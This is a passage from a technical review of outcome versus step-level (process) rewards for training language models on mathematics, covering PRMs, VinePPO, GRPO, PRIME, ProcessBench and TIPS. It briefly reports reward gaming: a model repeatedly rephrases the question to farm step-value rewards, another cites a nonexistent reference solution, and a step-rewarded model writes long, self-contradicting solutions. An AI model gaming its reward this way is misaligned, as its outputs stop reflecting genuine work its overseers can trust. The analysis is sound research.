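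Sampling more solutions helps only if the scorer can pick out the correct ones. On the easiest MATH problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the ORM can score too highly. The PRM's results held steady. In one showcase example, the PRM also ranked a correct solution first for a trigonometry problem that the model solved only about once in a thousand attempts. Probably only about two of the 1,860 solutions were correct, so a majority vote would have had little chance of selecting the right answer.

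However, the ORM's training set was about ten times as large as the PRM's and consisted of ordinary samples, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. The PRM might have done better because of how the team chose its training solutions rather than the step labels.

### Separating lucky answers from the location of errors

Lightman and colleagues addressed this in a smaller study, where their trained large PRM replaced the human labellers. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained three kinds of scorer on the same solutions. The first learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first bad step. The second learned from the large PRM's outcome labels, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed. The third learned from ordinary answer checks.

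The pens problem shows how the labels differ, assuming that the large PRM makes no mistakes:

| Attempt | Answer check | Outcome label from the large PRM | Step labels from the large PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line correct, answer 7 | right | right | all lines good |
| 60 − 18 = 48, answer 8 | wrong | wrong | line 1 good, line 2 bad |
| 60 − 18 = 48, then 48 ÷ 6 = 7 | right | wrong | line 1 good, line 2 bad |

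The large PRM's step labels and outcome labels are based on the same judgements of the same solutions. The step labels add only the location of the first error, so a difference between scorers trained on the two shows how much that location helps. The large PRM's outcome labels differ from those based on checking the final answer mainly when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, although the large PRM's own mistakes also cause some disagreements.

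When the scorers were used to pick the best of 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on answer checks came last. It therefore helped to stop labeling solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it helped further to label where the errors were.

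Lightman and colleagues suggest that lucky answers may be over-represented in MATH, which would make ordinary answer checks look worse than they are in other areas. They consider outcome labels from the large PRM a more relevant baseline. Step labels beat that baseline too, so lucky answers can't explain their whole advantage.

They use the same study to explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. A small number of step labels gave results similar to those from a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better when both were plentiful. In his July talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that denser feedback explains the part of the gap that lucky answers don't, and that this part "maybe could be closed with a lot more data". If he is right, knowing where the error is reduces the data a model needs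 but doesn't expand what it can learn.

### The missing training experiment

Lightman and colleagues tested only selection among finished solutions. In his talk, Lightman said the labels had only trained models to rate solutions, and he called training better solvers an open question. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread as saying that a solver learned from step rewards, since it describes a model that solved problems better because OpenAI rewarded each correct step.

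A developer with an answer checker doesn't need a scorer to pick from 1,860 solutions, because the checker will find a correct one if there is one. The PRM's lead therefore matters to users without a stored answer, but it doesn't show that a PRM would improve training when answers are available. A training reward is also more exposed to reward hacking than a selector, because the solver changes in response to the reward.

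Both studies came before large-scale reinforcement learning on checked answers. GRPO appeared in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. Uesato and colleagues trained a solver on right answers, but they collected fresh attempts in only five rounds, whereas R1-Zero generated new attempts at each of its 10,400 training steps.

The controlled study is good evidence that knowing where the errors are helps train a scorer, but it doesn't show how much this would help a solver. Uesato and colleagues support the claim about invalid reasoning, at least for short arithmetic problems. Lightman and colleagues provide less support for it because they graded each chosen solution by its final answer and didn't measure how often the reasoning was sound. Neither study isolates the benefit of rewarding the good part of a failed attempt.

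The claim that step-level feedback teaches models to reason in ways people endorse is also largely untested. OpenAI describes this feedback as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But its evidence comes from selecting solutions, not from training a solver to reason in ways people endorse. The DeepMind study came closer to testing this because its annotators judged the reasoning of trained solvers, though mistakes in grade-school arithmetic are a small part of what people might object to in a model's reasoning.

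Agrawal and colleagues now assume that step-level feedback is useful, and ask how to add it to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer checks. A small experiment in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It used GRPO to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. One version received a reward for right answers, and another for the share of its steps whose calculations matched the written solution, with a penalty for running too long. A program did the matching, so the experiment used step-level feedback but no PRM.

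Accuracy was 63.7% with step rewards and 53.8% with answer rewards. Each run made about 186,000 attempts, far fewer than R1-Zero's 5.3 million, so more sampling might have narrowed the gap. In a sample of 45 questions, however, the reasoning was valid about 10 times with step rewards and 18 times with answer rewards, contrary to the abstract's claim that step rewards improved validity. A difference of eight questions in so small a sample could be chance, but the likely explanation is that the step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, which a program that only compares calculations wouldn't detect.

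## The intermediate view: step-level credit computed from outcomes

Some researchers accept that each step should get its own credit but see no need for anyone to label steps. They argue that developers can compare steps by how often the model reaches a correct answer after each one, and that those who can sample freely can collect enough results to do this.

### Scoring a step by continuing from it

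The most direct method is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by repeated random sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Math-Shepherd* to train a PRM without human labels. They had a second model continue the solution from each step eight times, and estimated the step's value as the share of continuations that reached the right answer. They also tried a cruder label, which marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds, and used it for their main PRMs because it suited standard training software. The two labels produced about equally good PRMs.

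They then rewarded a solver with the PRM's score after every step. Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. With an ORM that scored only the finished solution, it reached 31.3% and 81.8%. With LLaMA2-7B, the PRM's lead over the ORM was 0.8 points on MATH and 2.4 on GSM8K. These leads are small, and the ORM is itself a learned scorer. The only method in the comparison that used answer checks directly was fine-tuning on right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well reinforcement learning on checked answers would have done.

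Monte Carlo estimation requires a lot of extra sampling. If an attempt has ten steps and the model generates eight continuations from the start of each step, scoring that one attempt takes 80 continuations. Most of them start partway through the attempt, so if the steps are equally long, the extra text amounts to 44 full attempts.

The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error with eight continuations is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 0.18. Nearly three times in ten, the estimate will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. The change in value is even noisier because it is the difference between two estimates. For a step that raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.8, the standard error of the change is 0.23, so even this large improvement is only 1.3 standard errors.

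A developer who only wants to find the first error can use fewer continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search that begins in the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there reaches the right answer, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first half. For ten steps this takes at most four rounds, or 32 continuations. The search treats one success as proof that the steps so far are correct, so it often accepts a false step.

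Training a PRM on the results of sampled continuations is another way to save computation. The PRM learns to predict whether continuations from a step would reach a correct answer, so it can score new steps without sampling from them. In this approach, everything the PRM learns comes from the answer checker and the sampling.

### Rewarding the change in value

Using step values directly as rewards causes problems in reinforcement learning because rewards add up over an attempt. Suppose a useful step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. If the reward is the step's value, the model gets 0.8 for the step and another 0.8 each time it restates the step, because the chance of success stays at 0.8. If the reward is the change in value, the model gets 0.3 once and nothing for restating the step. When Setlur and colleagues used step values measured by a strong second model as rewards, the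 model being trained learned to rephrase the question repeatedly instead of solving it.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantage, or change in value at each step, is a sound reward whichever model measures it. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the final reward minus the starting value, which depends on the problem and the measuring model but not on the solver being trained. Subtracting the starting value doesn't change which attempts are best, so the solver with the highest total advantage also has the highest real reward.

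Their Theorem 6 extends this to estimated advantages. If a solver comes within δ of the best possible total under the estimates, its shortfall in real reward is at most

2H√C × ε + δ

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimates. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which some solver could take a step more often than that step appears in the data used to measure ε. If H = 10, C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.4. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but its guarantee is weak at realistic error rates.

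Theorem 7 shows that even exact step values have no such guarantee. The proof uses a two-step problem in which the solver chooses route A or route B, then finishes well or carelessly. The measuring model takes route A and finishes carelessly on either route, so the measured value is 0 for route A and 1/2 for route B.

| Choices | Real reward | Sum of step values | Sum of changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|
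| A, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A, careless finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, good finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| B, careless finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A solver trained on step values learns to take route B and finish well, because that gives the highest sum, 7/6. It earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1. A solver trained on the changes in value takes route A, because those changes add up to the real reward in every row.

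### Which model should measure progress

Outcome training already credits a step, on average, with the change it makes in the solver's own chance of success. In the pens problem, the correct opening raised that chance from 0.25 to 0.40. Under GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, an attempt with that opening gets +0.75 if it succeeds, which happens 40% of the time, and −0.25 otherwise. The average is +0.15, the same as the increase in the chance of success. Adding the solver's own advantage as a bonus would therefore strengthen the average update without changing its direction.

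Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. A very weak prover fails from every step and a very strong one succeeds from every step, so neither can tell a good step from a bad one. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the solver K tries and count a success if any try is right. For the first two lines of the failed pens attempt, the changes in value would be:

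| Prover | Line 1 (correct) | Line 2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| One try | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Best of 4 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Best of 32 | +0.00 | −0.03 |

The contrast is sharper with four tries than with one, but it nearly disappears with 32 because the prover recovers from almost any bad step. Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern when they used such provers to guide a search over a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's steps. Best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For a 27-billion-parameter solver, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

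For reinforcement learning, they trained a PRM, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict the prover's advantages, and added its scores to the outcome reward. On MATH, this raised the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by 11% and 15%, in both cases over 7% more than outcome rewards alone. Training also reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times as fast. The best prover for both solvers was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Its scores remained useful even though both solvers overtook it within a few updates.

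This is the strongest evidence in this group that step rewards can greatly speed up training. The speed-up is in the solver's training iterations, though, and excludes the continuations used to train the verifier. The method also needs a well-chosen prover, and Setlur and colleagues know of no automatic way to keep choosing good ones as the solver improves.

A bad prover can do harm despite Theorem 6, which covers only a solver that maximizes its total advantage over the whole attempt. In the update formula of Setlur and colleagues, the bonus for a step is only that step's own change in value. Suppose the solver in the two-route problem has learned to finish well, and the bonus has the same weight as the outcome reward. Route A then scores 1 + 0 = 1 and route B scores 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, so the careless prover's bonus makes the solver favor the worse route. Crediting each step with all later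 changes as well would prevent this, but those changes add up to the final reward minus a constant, so the average update would point the same way as with outcome rewards alone. The prover can speed up learning only because its bonus departs from the real objective, which is why Setlur and colleagues require its ratings of steps not to conflict too much with the solver's.

### Less noise from the solver's own continuations

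*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the solver itself to measure progress. Standard PPO uses a second network to predict the value of each partial attempt, but when the researchers tested that network on mathematics problems, it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. This may explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping it. VinePPO instead estimates values by sampling fresh continuations from each step. It then gives every token in a step the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it. The solver doesn't train on the continuations.

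Setlur and colleagues object that the average update is then the same as with outcome rewards alone, so training should gain more from a separate prover. They are right about the average, but VinePPO also reduces noise. Under outcome rewards, the credit for the correct opening in the pens problem is either +0.75 or −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.49 around the true value of +0.15. With eight continuations before the step and eight after it, VinePPO's estimate has a standard error of 0.23. A developer could also reduce the noise by sampling more ordinary attempts, so the two approaches should be compared by how much compute they need.

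Kazemnejad and colleagues made that comparison with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Every method trained on 64 attempts per question, and VinePPO sampled its continuations in addition to these. Its iterations were generally slower, but it passed the best accuracy of PPO, GRPO and the other baselines in as little as a third of the time. It did so even though most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, and it used much of its sampling to evaluate those steps.

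VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the baselines at the same training accuracy, which suggests that it generalized better from each problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, so even a developer with unlimited attempts may have reason to want more accurate step-level credit.

### GRPO's shared openings

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) Sullivan argues that it computes step rewards anyway. When several attempts in a group begin with the same tokens, they act as different continuations of that opening, so their average result estimates its value. Sullivan constructs a PRM that scores shared openings this way, with a training objective similar to GRPO's.

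In the pens example, five of eight attempts opened with 5 × 12 = 60, and two of those succeeded. The other three opened with 5 × 12 = 50 and failed. The implied values are 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 for the first opening and 0 for the second. The whole group's value is 0.25, so the changes are +0.15 and −0.25. These are Monte Carlo estimates from five and three continuations, and they require no sampling beyond the original eight attempts.

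The quality of these estimates depends on how much the attempts' openings overlap. Once an attempt differs from all the others by a single token, the average covers that attempt alone, and the step reward is its final result. Sullivan reports that overlapping openings are very common. But if two attempts agree on each next token 98% of the time, they share their first 100 tokens only 13% of the time and almost never share their first 500. GRPO's built-in step credit is therefore likely to be best near the beginning of an attempt and poor in the later parts of a long one. VinePPO's continuations create shared openings at every step, so its credit stays informative to the end.

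### Learning step scores from whole attempts

A developer can also train a scorer on the results of whole attempts and read step scores out of it. In the method of *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), the scorer is itself a language model. Its score for an attempt is based on how much more probable it makes the text than a fixed reference model does:

score = log(probability under the scorer ÷ probability under the reference)

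Training raises this score for right attempts and lowers it for wrong ones. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.3, the token contributes log 2, or +0.69, when the scorer gives it 0.6, and −0.69 when the scorer gives it 0.15. A step's score is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement.

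PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards; Cui et al., 2025) uses such a scorer during reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, explains the procedure. The solver makes several attempts at each problem, the answer checker marks them, and the scorer trains on those marks. The solver's advantages combine the token scores with the outcome rewards, using the other attempts at the same problem as the baseline. Because the scorer keeps training on the solver's latest attempts, it can adjust as the solver changes.

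Checked answers constrain only the total score of an attempt, so in the failed pens attempt, a scorer could attribute the failure to line 3 instead of line 2 and still predict it correctly. It can learn to attribute the failure to the false subtraction in line 2 only from other attempts in which one line appears without the other. GRPO also depends on comparing attempts in this way, although a trained scorer may be able to generalize between similar but not identical steps.

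*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls scorers of this kind "implicit PRMs". It also includes FreePRM, which generates its own step labels from whether the final answer was right. The word "implicit" can mislead, because PRIME removes the need to label steps but still trains and runs a PRM, a second model that scores them.

### Weighting tokens without a step scorer

Two methods from 2026 keep the outcome reward and change only how much of it each token receives. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) computes how much a small change in the network's input at each earlier token would affect the probability of the answer the model wrote. Tokens with a large effect get a larger share of the attempt's advantage than filler words do. This takes one forward and one backward pass, with no continuations and no second model.

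Pala and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and, separately, with GRAIL. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models were 3.6 points more accurate with GRAIL, with individual gains between 2.55 and 4.32 points. Qwen3-8B had one of the largest gains on a single benchmark, rising from 36.67% to 47.78% on AIME 2024. It answered each of the test's 30 problems three times, so this is ten more correct answers out of 90. Pala and colleagues report that no benchmark got worse, but one model lost slightly on two of them. Their significance test treats 30 pairs of results as independent even though each model supplied six of them, so the p-value of about one in 100 million overstates the certainty.

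GRAIL's weights show which tokens mattered to the answer, but not whether those tokens were correct. In the failed pens attempt, the final 8 depends on the false 48, which depends on the correct 60. The 48 and the 60 could both get large weights, and because the attempt failed, training would discourage both. GRAIL can reduce the noise from filler, but it still needs comparisons between attempts to tell the correct line from the incorrect one.

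Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, take their credit weights from a teacher. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here checked answers. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference answer or a verified solution. When the model was trained only on this teacher's predictions, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell, and the model began to cite a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

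Yang and colleagues therefore use the answer check to decide whether to reinforce or discourage each token. The teacher affects only the size of the update, which depends on how much more or less probable the token becomes when the model is given the reference. On problems that combine images and text, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did better after 200 steps of this training than after 400 steps of GRPO. The method needs only one additional forward pass, but its step information may not come from outcomes alone, because if the reference is a full worked solution, somebody has already supplied the correct steps.

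### How much of the PRM is left

These methods support the outcome-only camp in that human step labels look dispensable for improving accuracy. With the possible exception of self-distillation from worked solutions, the methods get their step-level credit from answer checks. The results also support step-level feedback, because VinePPO and GRAIL both beat GRPO with the same answer checks. Spreading credit evenly over an attempt appears to waste some of the information in it.

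A separate PRM is harder to justify when sampling is plentiful. In Math-Shepherd and the work of Setlur and colleagues, the PRM replaces continuations that would take too much compute to run every time. VinePPO runs them, and Setlur and colleagues suggest that their prover could do the same, which would also avoid the verifier's errors. A PRM may still require less compute for long attempts, where each continuation takes more.

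Some step-level credit seems necessary, since even GRPO supplies a rough form of it by comparing attempts. R1-Zero's success shows that this rough credit can be enough to learn difficult mathematics. Finer credit adds speed, and perhaps more learning from each problem.

This approach is much less useful to researchers who want valid reasoning, because it rewards steps for leading to right answers, whether or not the steps are valid. Suppose a solver always wrote 60 − 18 = 48 and then 48 ÷ 6 = 7. The two errors cancel, so every continuation from the false subtraction would reach the right answer, and the subtraction would get the highest possible value.

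## Does outcome training make models reliable checkers of steps?

Rewarding correct answers can make a model check its work more often without making the checks reliable. If the checks do become reliable, the model can do a PRM's job itself, without a separate scorer. Checking can mean judging a solution from another source, judging the model's own finished solution, or noticing a mistake while still working. The four-premise argument is about noticing mistakes during the work, but most of the favourable evidence is about judging solutions from other sources.

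### Reasoning models as judges on ProcessBench

The fullest case for outcome training comes from *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which compares reasoning models prompted to act as judges with PRMs trained on step labels. The comparison uses ProcessBench, which has four sets of solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the judge finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error. A judge that passed every solution would therefore score 0.

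| Judge | Main training | Average F1 | First errors found, hardest set | Correct solutions passed, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 71.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 83.5 | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels | 78.3 | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 76.7 | 59.0% | 83.8% |
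| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels | 73.5 | 55.2% | 83.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 53.0 | 27.8% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General instruction tuning | 49.3 | 24.1% | 92.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on answers can produce a good judge of steps without any step labels. But the judges in the table also differ in other ways. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 write out an analysis before judging, while the Qwen PRMs score each step directly. Writing out an analysis can raise scores a lot by itself. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 47.5 when it had to give its labels immediately and 63.8 when it could reason first, with no training in between. Writing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same paper lists GenPRM-32B, a PRM that also reasons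 in writing, at 77.6, six points below QwQ-32B.

QwQ-32B beats a PRM with more than twice as many parameters, so size doesn't explain its lead, although size may help the much larger DeepSeek-R1. But among the 7-billion-parameter models, the PRM beats the distilled reasoner by 20 points. The distilled model learned by copying R1's outputs, so its low score is stronger evidence against copied reasoning in small models than against outcome rewards.

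DeepSeek-R1's training also included worked examples and learned reward models, so it isn't a clean example of outcome training either. R1-Zero would have been a better test, but Feng and colleagues didn't include it.

### Does judging improve as a model learns to solve?

Feng and colleagues also obtained more direct evidence by following one model through training. They started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and rewarded its answers to problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set. Its accuracy and ProcessBench F1 rose together. On the two easier problem sets, F1 climbed steeply within the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy.

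Two groups later trained other models on the same problem set, again rewarding only final answers, and measured how well the models judged solutions before and after training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked their models whether complete solutions from a distilled DeepSeek model were correct. *Inducing Process Supervision* includes a similar training run as a control and tests it on ProcessBench.

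| Starting model | Test of judging | Before | After training on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong verdicts | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong verdicts | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right-or-wrong verdicts | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | ProcessBench F1 | 63.8 | 62.8 |

Only one of the four models improved by more than a point. All four had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Feng and colleagues began with a base model that had not. Part of the early jump in their run may therefore come from the model learning to follow the judging prompt, for example by naming a step in the requested format, rather than from better judgement. They ran no control to separate the two.

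Model size may also explain the difference, since both 7-billion-parameter models improved and the smaller ones didn't. The Qwen3 run is a weak test of whether judging improves with solving, because training barely changed how well that model solved problems. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points on one contest and fell by 3.1 on another.

As further evidence, Feng and colleagues sorted the ProcessBench problems by whether a model could solve them and whether it judged the accompanying solution correctly. They found a strong association using a chi-square test, which checks whether two properties occur together more often than chance would explain. QwQ-32B judged correctly on 83% of the problems it solved and 72% of those it failed. But difficulty could explain this association even if practice at solving did nothing for judging, since a hard problem is harder to solve and its solutions are harder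 to judge.

Some of the counts support outcome training more strongly than the test does. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, judged correctly on 73% of the problems it solved and only 31% of those it failed. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the figures are 82% and 69%. The reasoning models judge fairly well even on problems they failed, so they can't simply be solving the problem and comparing answers.

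Solving the problem seems to help the weaker model judge. When Feng and colleagues gave each judge its own solution as a reference, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved, while QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. They report that Qwen's average rose from 45.1 to 63.9, but the four scores behind the 63.9 average 58.8, so the gain is 13.7 points instead of 18.8. Elsewhere they report 49.3 for the same model without a reference, which would make the gain 9.5 points.

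### Judging one's own finished solutions

A model that judges well could rerank its own attempts. Feng and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on three mathematics contests. They then picked one solution per problem by majority vote, by scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, or by the model's own scores.

With 64 solutions per problem, the external PRM and majority voting had identical scores for both models on all three contests. Self-scoring did slightly better, raising QwQ-32B from 86.7% to 90.0% on AIME 2024 and from 76.7% to 80.0% on AIME 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 from 76.7% to 83.3% on AIME 2025. The other three comparisons showed no change. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so each model gained only two problems in total. Majority voting missed nine problems for which QwQ-32B had generated at least one correct solution, and eight for which DeepSeek-R1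 had. Self-scoring recovered only about a quarter of these.

On the hardest problems, the models judge their own solutions poorly. On one problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were right (3.6% precision), and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39, of which 10 were right (25.6%). Feng and colleagues list a difficulty for each problem, apparently the number of right solutions among the 64, which here is 3 for QwQ-32B and 19 for DeepSeek-R1. Accepting solutions at random would have given precisions of 4.7% and 29.7%, so neither model did better than chance. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher because more of its solutions were right, so the difference doesn't support Feng and colleagues' interpretation that stronger solvers evaluate themselves more reliably.

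The models did a little better on the other hard problems in the list. Over 12 problems, QwQ-32B accepted 6 of its 18 right solutions (33%) and 168 of its 750 wrong ones (22%). Over 14 problems, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 35% of its right solutions and 21% of its wrong ones. The models can tell right solutions from wrong ones slightly, but nowhere near well enough to trust a solution because the model that wrote it accepts it.

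Feng and colleagues draw different conclusions from this analysis in the paper's two abstracts. In the conference proceedings, they call for "combined training with process supervision" as well as more reinforcement learning. In the second version of the preprint, they call only for more reinforcement learning and add that a PRM "may not be essential". The proceedings version fits the hard-problem results better, and even in the preprint's main text they suggest joint training with process supervision as one remedy. A developer could also train the judging itself on answer checks.

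### Training a judge on its verdicts

*Inducing Process Supervision* introduces a method of this kind called TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, labels every step as valid or invalid, and ends with a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the answer check and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the step labels, but when the verdict is correct, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including whatever step labels it contains.

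Line 2 of the failed pens attempt contains the error 60 − 18 = 48. One judge might redo the subtraction, mark the line as invalid and reject the answer, while another might skim the solution and accept it. Training would reinforce the first judge's reasoning and discourage the second's. But a third judge that wrongly blamed line 3 and rejected the answer would earn the same reward as the first, so the method depends on accurate step checks leading to correct verdicts more often over many solutions.

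After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, above the 72-billion-parameter PRM (78.3) but below OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The Qwen3 instruct model of the same size rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Some of the thinking model's improvement probably came from learning how to present its judgements. Before training, it scored lower on grade-school problems (52.1) than on harder competition problems (70.1), which suggests that something other than mathematical ability was limiting its score.

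The written reasoning seems to matter more than the kind of label. TIPS trained an implicit PRM, which derives its step scores from token probabilities, on the same 3,200 right-or-wrong labels. It scored only 26.7, and only 41.5 with 197,000 labels.

Two annotators also examined 60 judgements by the trained instruct model. The model found the first error in 47 cases and explained it correctly in 38 of those, so its explanation was faulty about one time in five even when it had found the error.

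TIPS suggests that judging and solving are separate skills. The thinking model gained 24.9 points as a judge but only 0.8 and 1.6 points at solving problems from two contests. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 74.2% of the problems in one of those contests, against the thinking model's 54.6%, but scored about five points lower as a judge. Rewarding a model's verdicts therefore seems a much more reliable way to get a good judge than rewarding its answers. The trained judge is still a PRM, but nobody had to supply step labels to train it.

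### What the TIPS bound guarantees

The TIPS researchers support their method with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z;Y|R) ≥ H(D|R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D|Y,R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true validity of each step, and D whether the final answer is right. R is the model's internal representation after reading the problem and solution but before writing anything. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the steps beyond what R already contains. The terms on the right are:

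- H(D|R), the difficulty of the verdict. It measures how uncertain the outcome still is after reading alone. It can't exceed 1 bit, and it is 0 if the model can tell at a glance whether the answer is right.
- H_b(P_e), the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate P_e. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time costs 0.47 bits, and one that is wrong 1% of the time costs 0.08.
- H(D|Y,R), the residual. It measures how uncertain the outcome would remain if someone revealed which steps are valid. Lucky answers raise it, because knowing that a step is false then doesn't settle whether the answer is wrong.

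If the judge's verdicts are rarely wrong, little uncertainty about the outcome can remain after the reasoning, so the reasoning must have provided information equal to the difference between the first two terms. Some of that information, but no more than the residual, may be about the outcome and not the steps, so the rest must be about the steps.

With 0.9 bits of difficulty, a 10% error rate and a residual of 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33 bits about the steps. If the residual is 0.5 bits, the lower bound falls to −0.07 and guarantees nothing, though the reasoning may still be informative.

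The bound can never exceed 1 bit because the outcome is a single yes or no, while locating the error in the earlier ten-line example takes 3.3 bits. A judge whose entire reasoning was a correct "the answer is wrong" would satisfy the bound. The bound explains why verdict training should favour some attention to the steps, but only the ProcessBench scores show that the judge finds the right line.

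### Where verdict training falls short

The residual helps explain why TIPS works less well for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many turns. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first wrong action, three Qwen3 models gained 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 points, and none exceeded 50%. An agent often fails because it skipped a necessary action or searched in an unproductive direction. Every step it did take may be acceptable, so knowing that the task failed does little to help judge any of them.

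Verdicts can also improve while step judgements get worse. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts quickly became more accurate, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then declined. A version of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and kept its gains. The researchers suspect that the first model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without working through the steps. A developer who measured only verdict accuracy would have missed the decline. The researchers suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start to get shorter, because checking for these signs requires no step labels.

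TIPS gained almost nothing without written reasoning. When the instruct model had to output labels directly, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points when it could reason first. The direct model's verdicts also became less accurate. This isn't conclusive evidence that judging steps well requires written reasoning, because the direct model's outputs hardly varied between samples. Most groups would therefore have contained identical verdicts and provided no training signal.

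### Catching mistakes while solving

ProcessBench gives a model a finished solution and instructs it to look for errors. A model that is still solving a problem has to detect errors without that instruction, in an unfinished solution whose steps it has just written and judged plausible.

Studies of what reasoning models write suggest that most of their checking doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer, using 3,427 attempts from each model. Over 90% of the later reflections left the answer as it was, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even less benefit from DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer,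 which rescued only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

These percentages understate how well the checks work, because a check can't fix an answer that is already right. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and checking adds 3 points, checking has fixed a net 15% of the wrong answers, which is useful but far from reliable. Kang and colleagues also count everything before the first answer as forward reasoning, so their figures leave out the checks made before that answer, which the four-premise argument mainly relies on.

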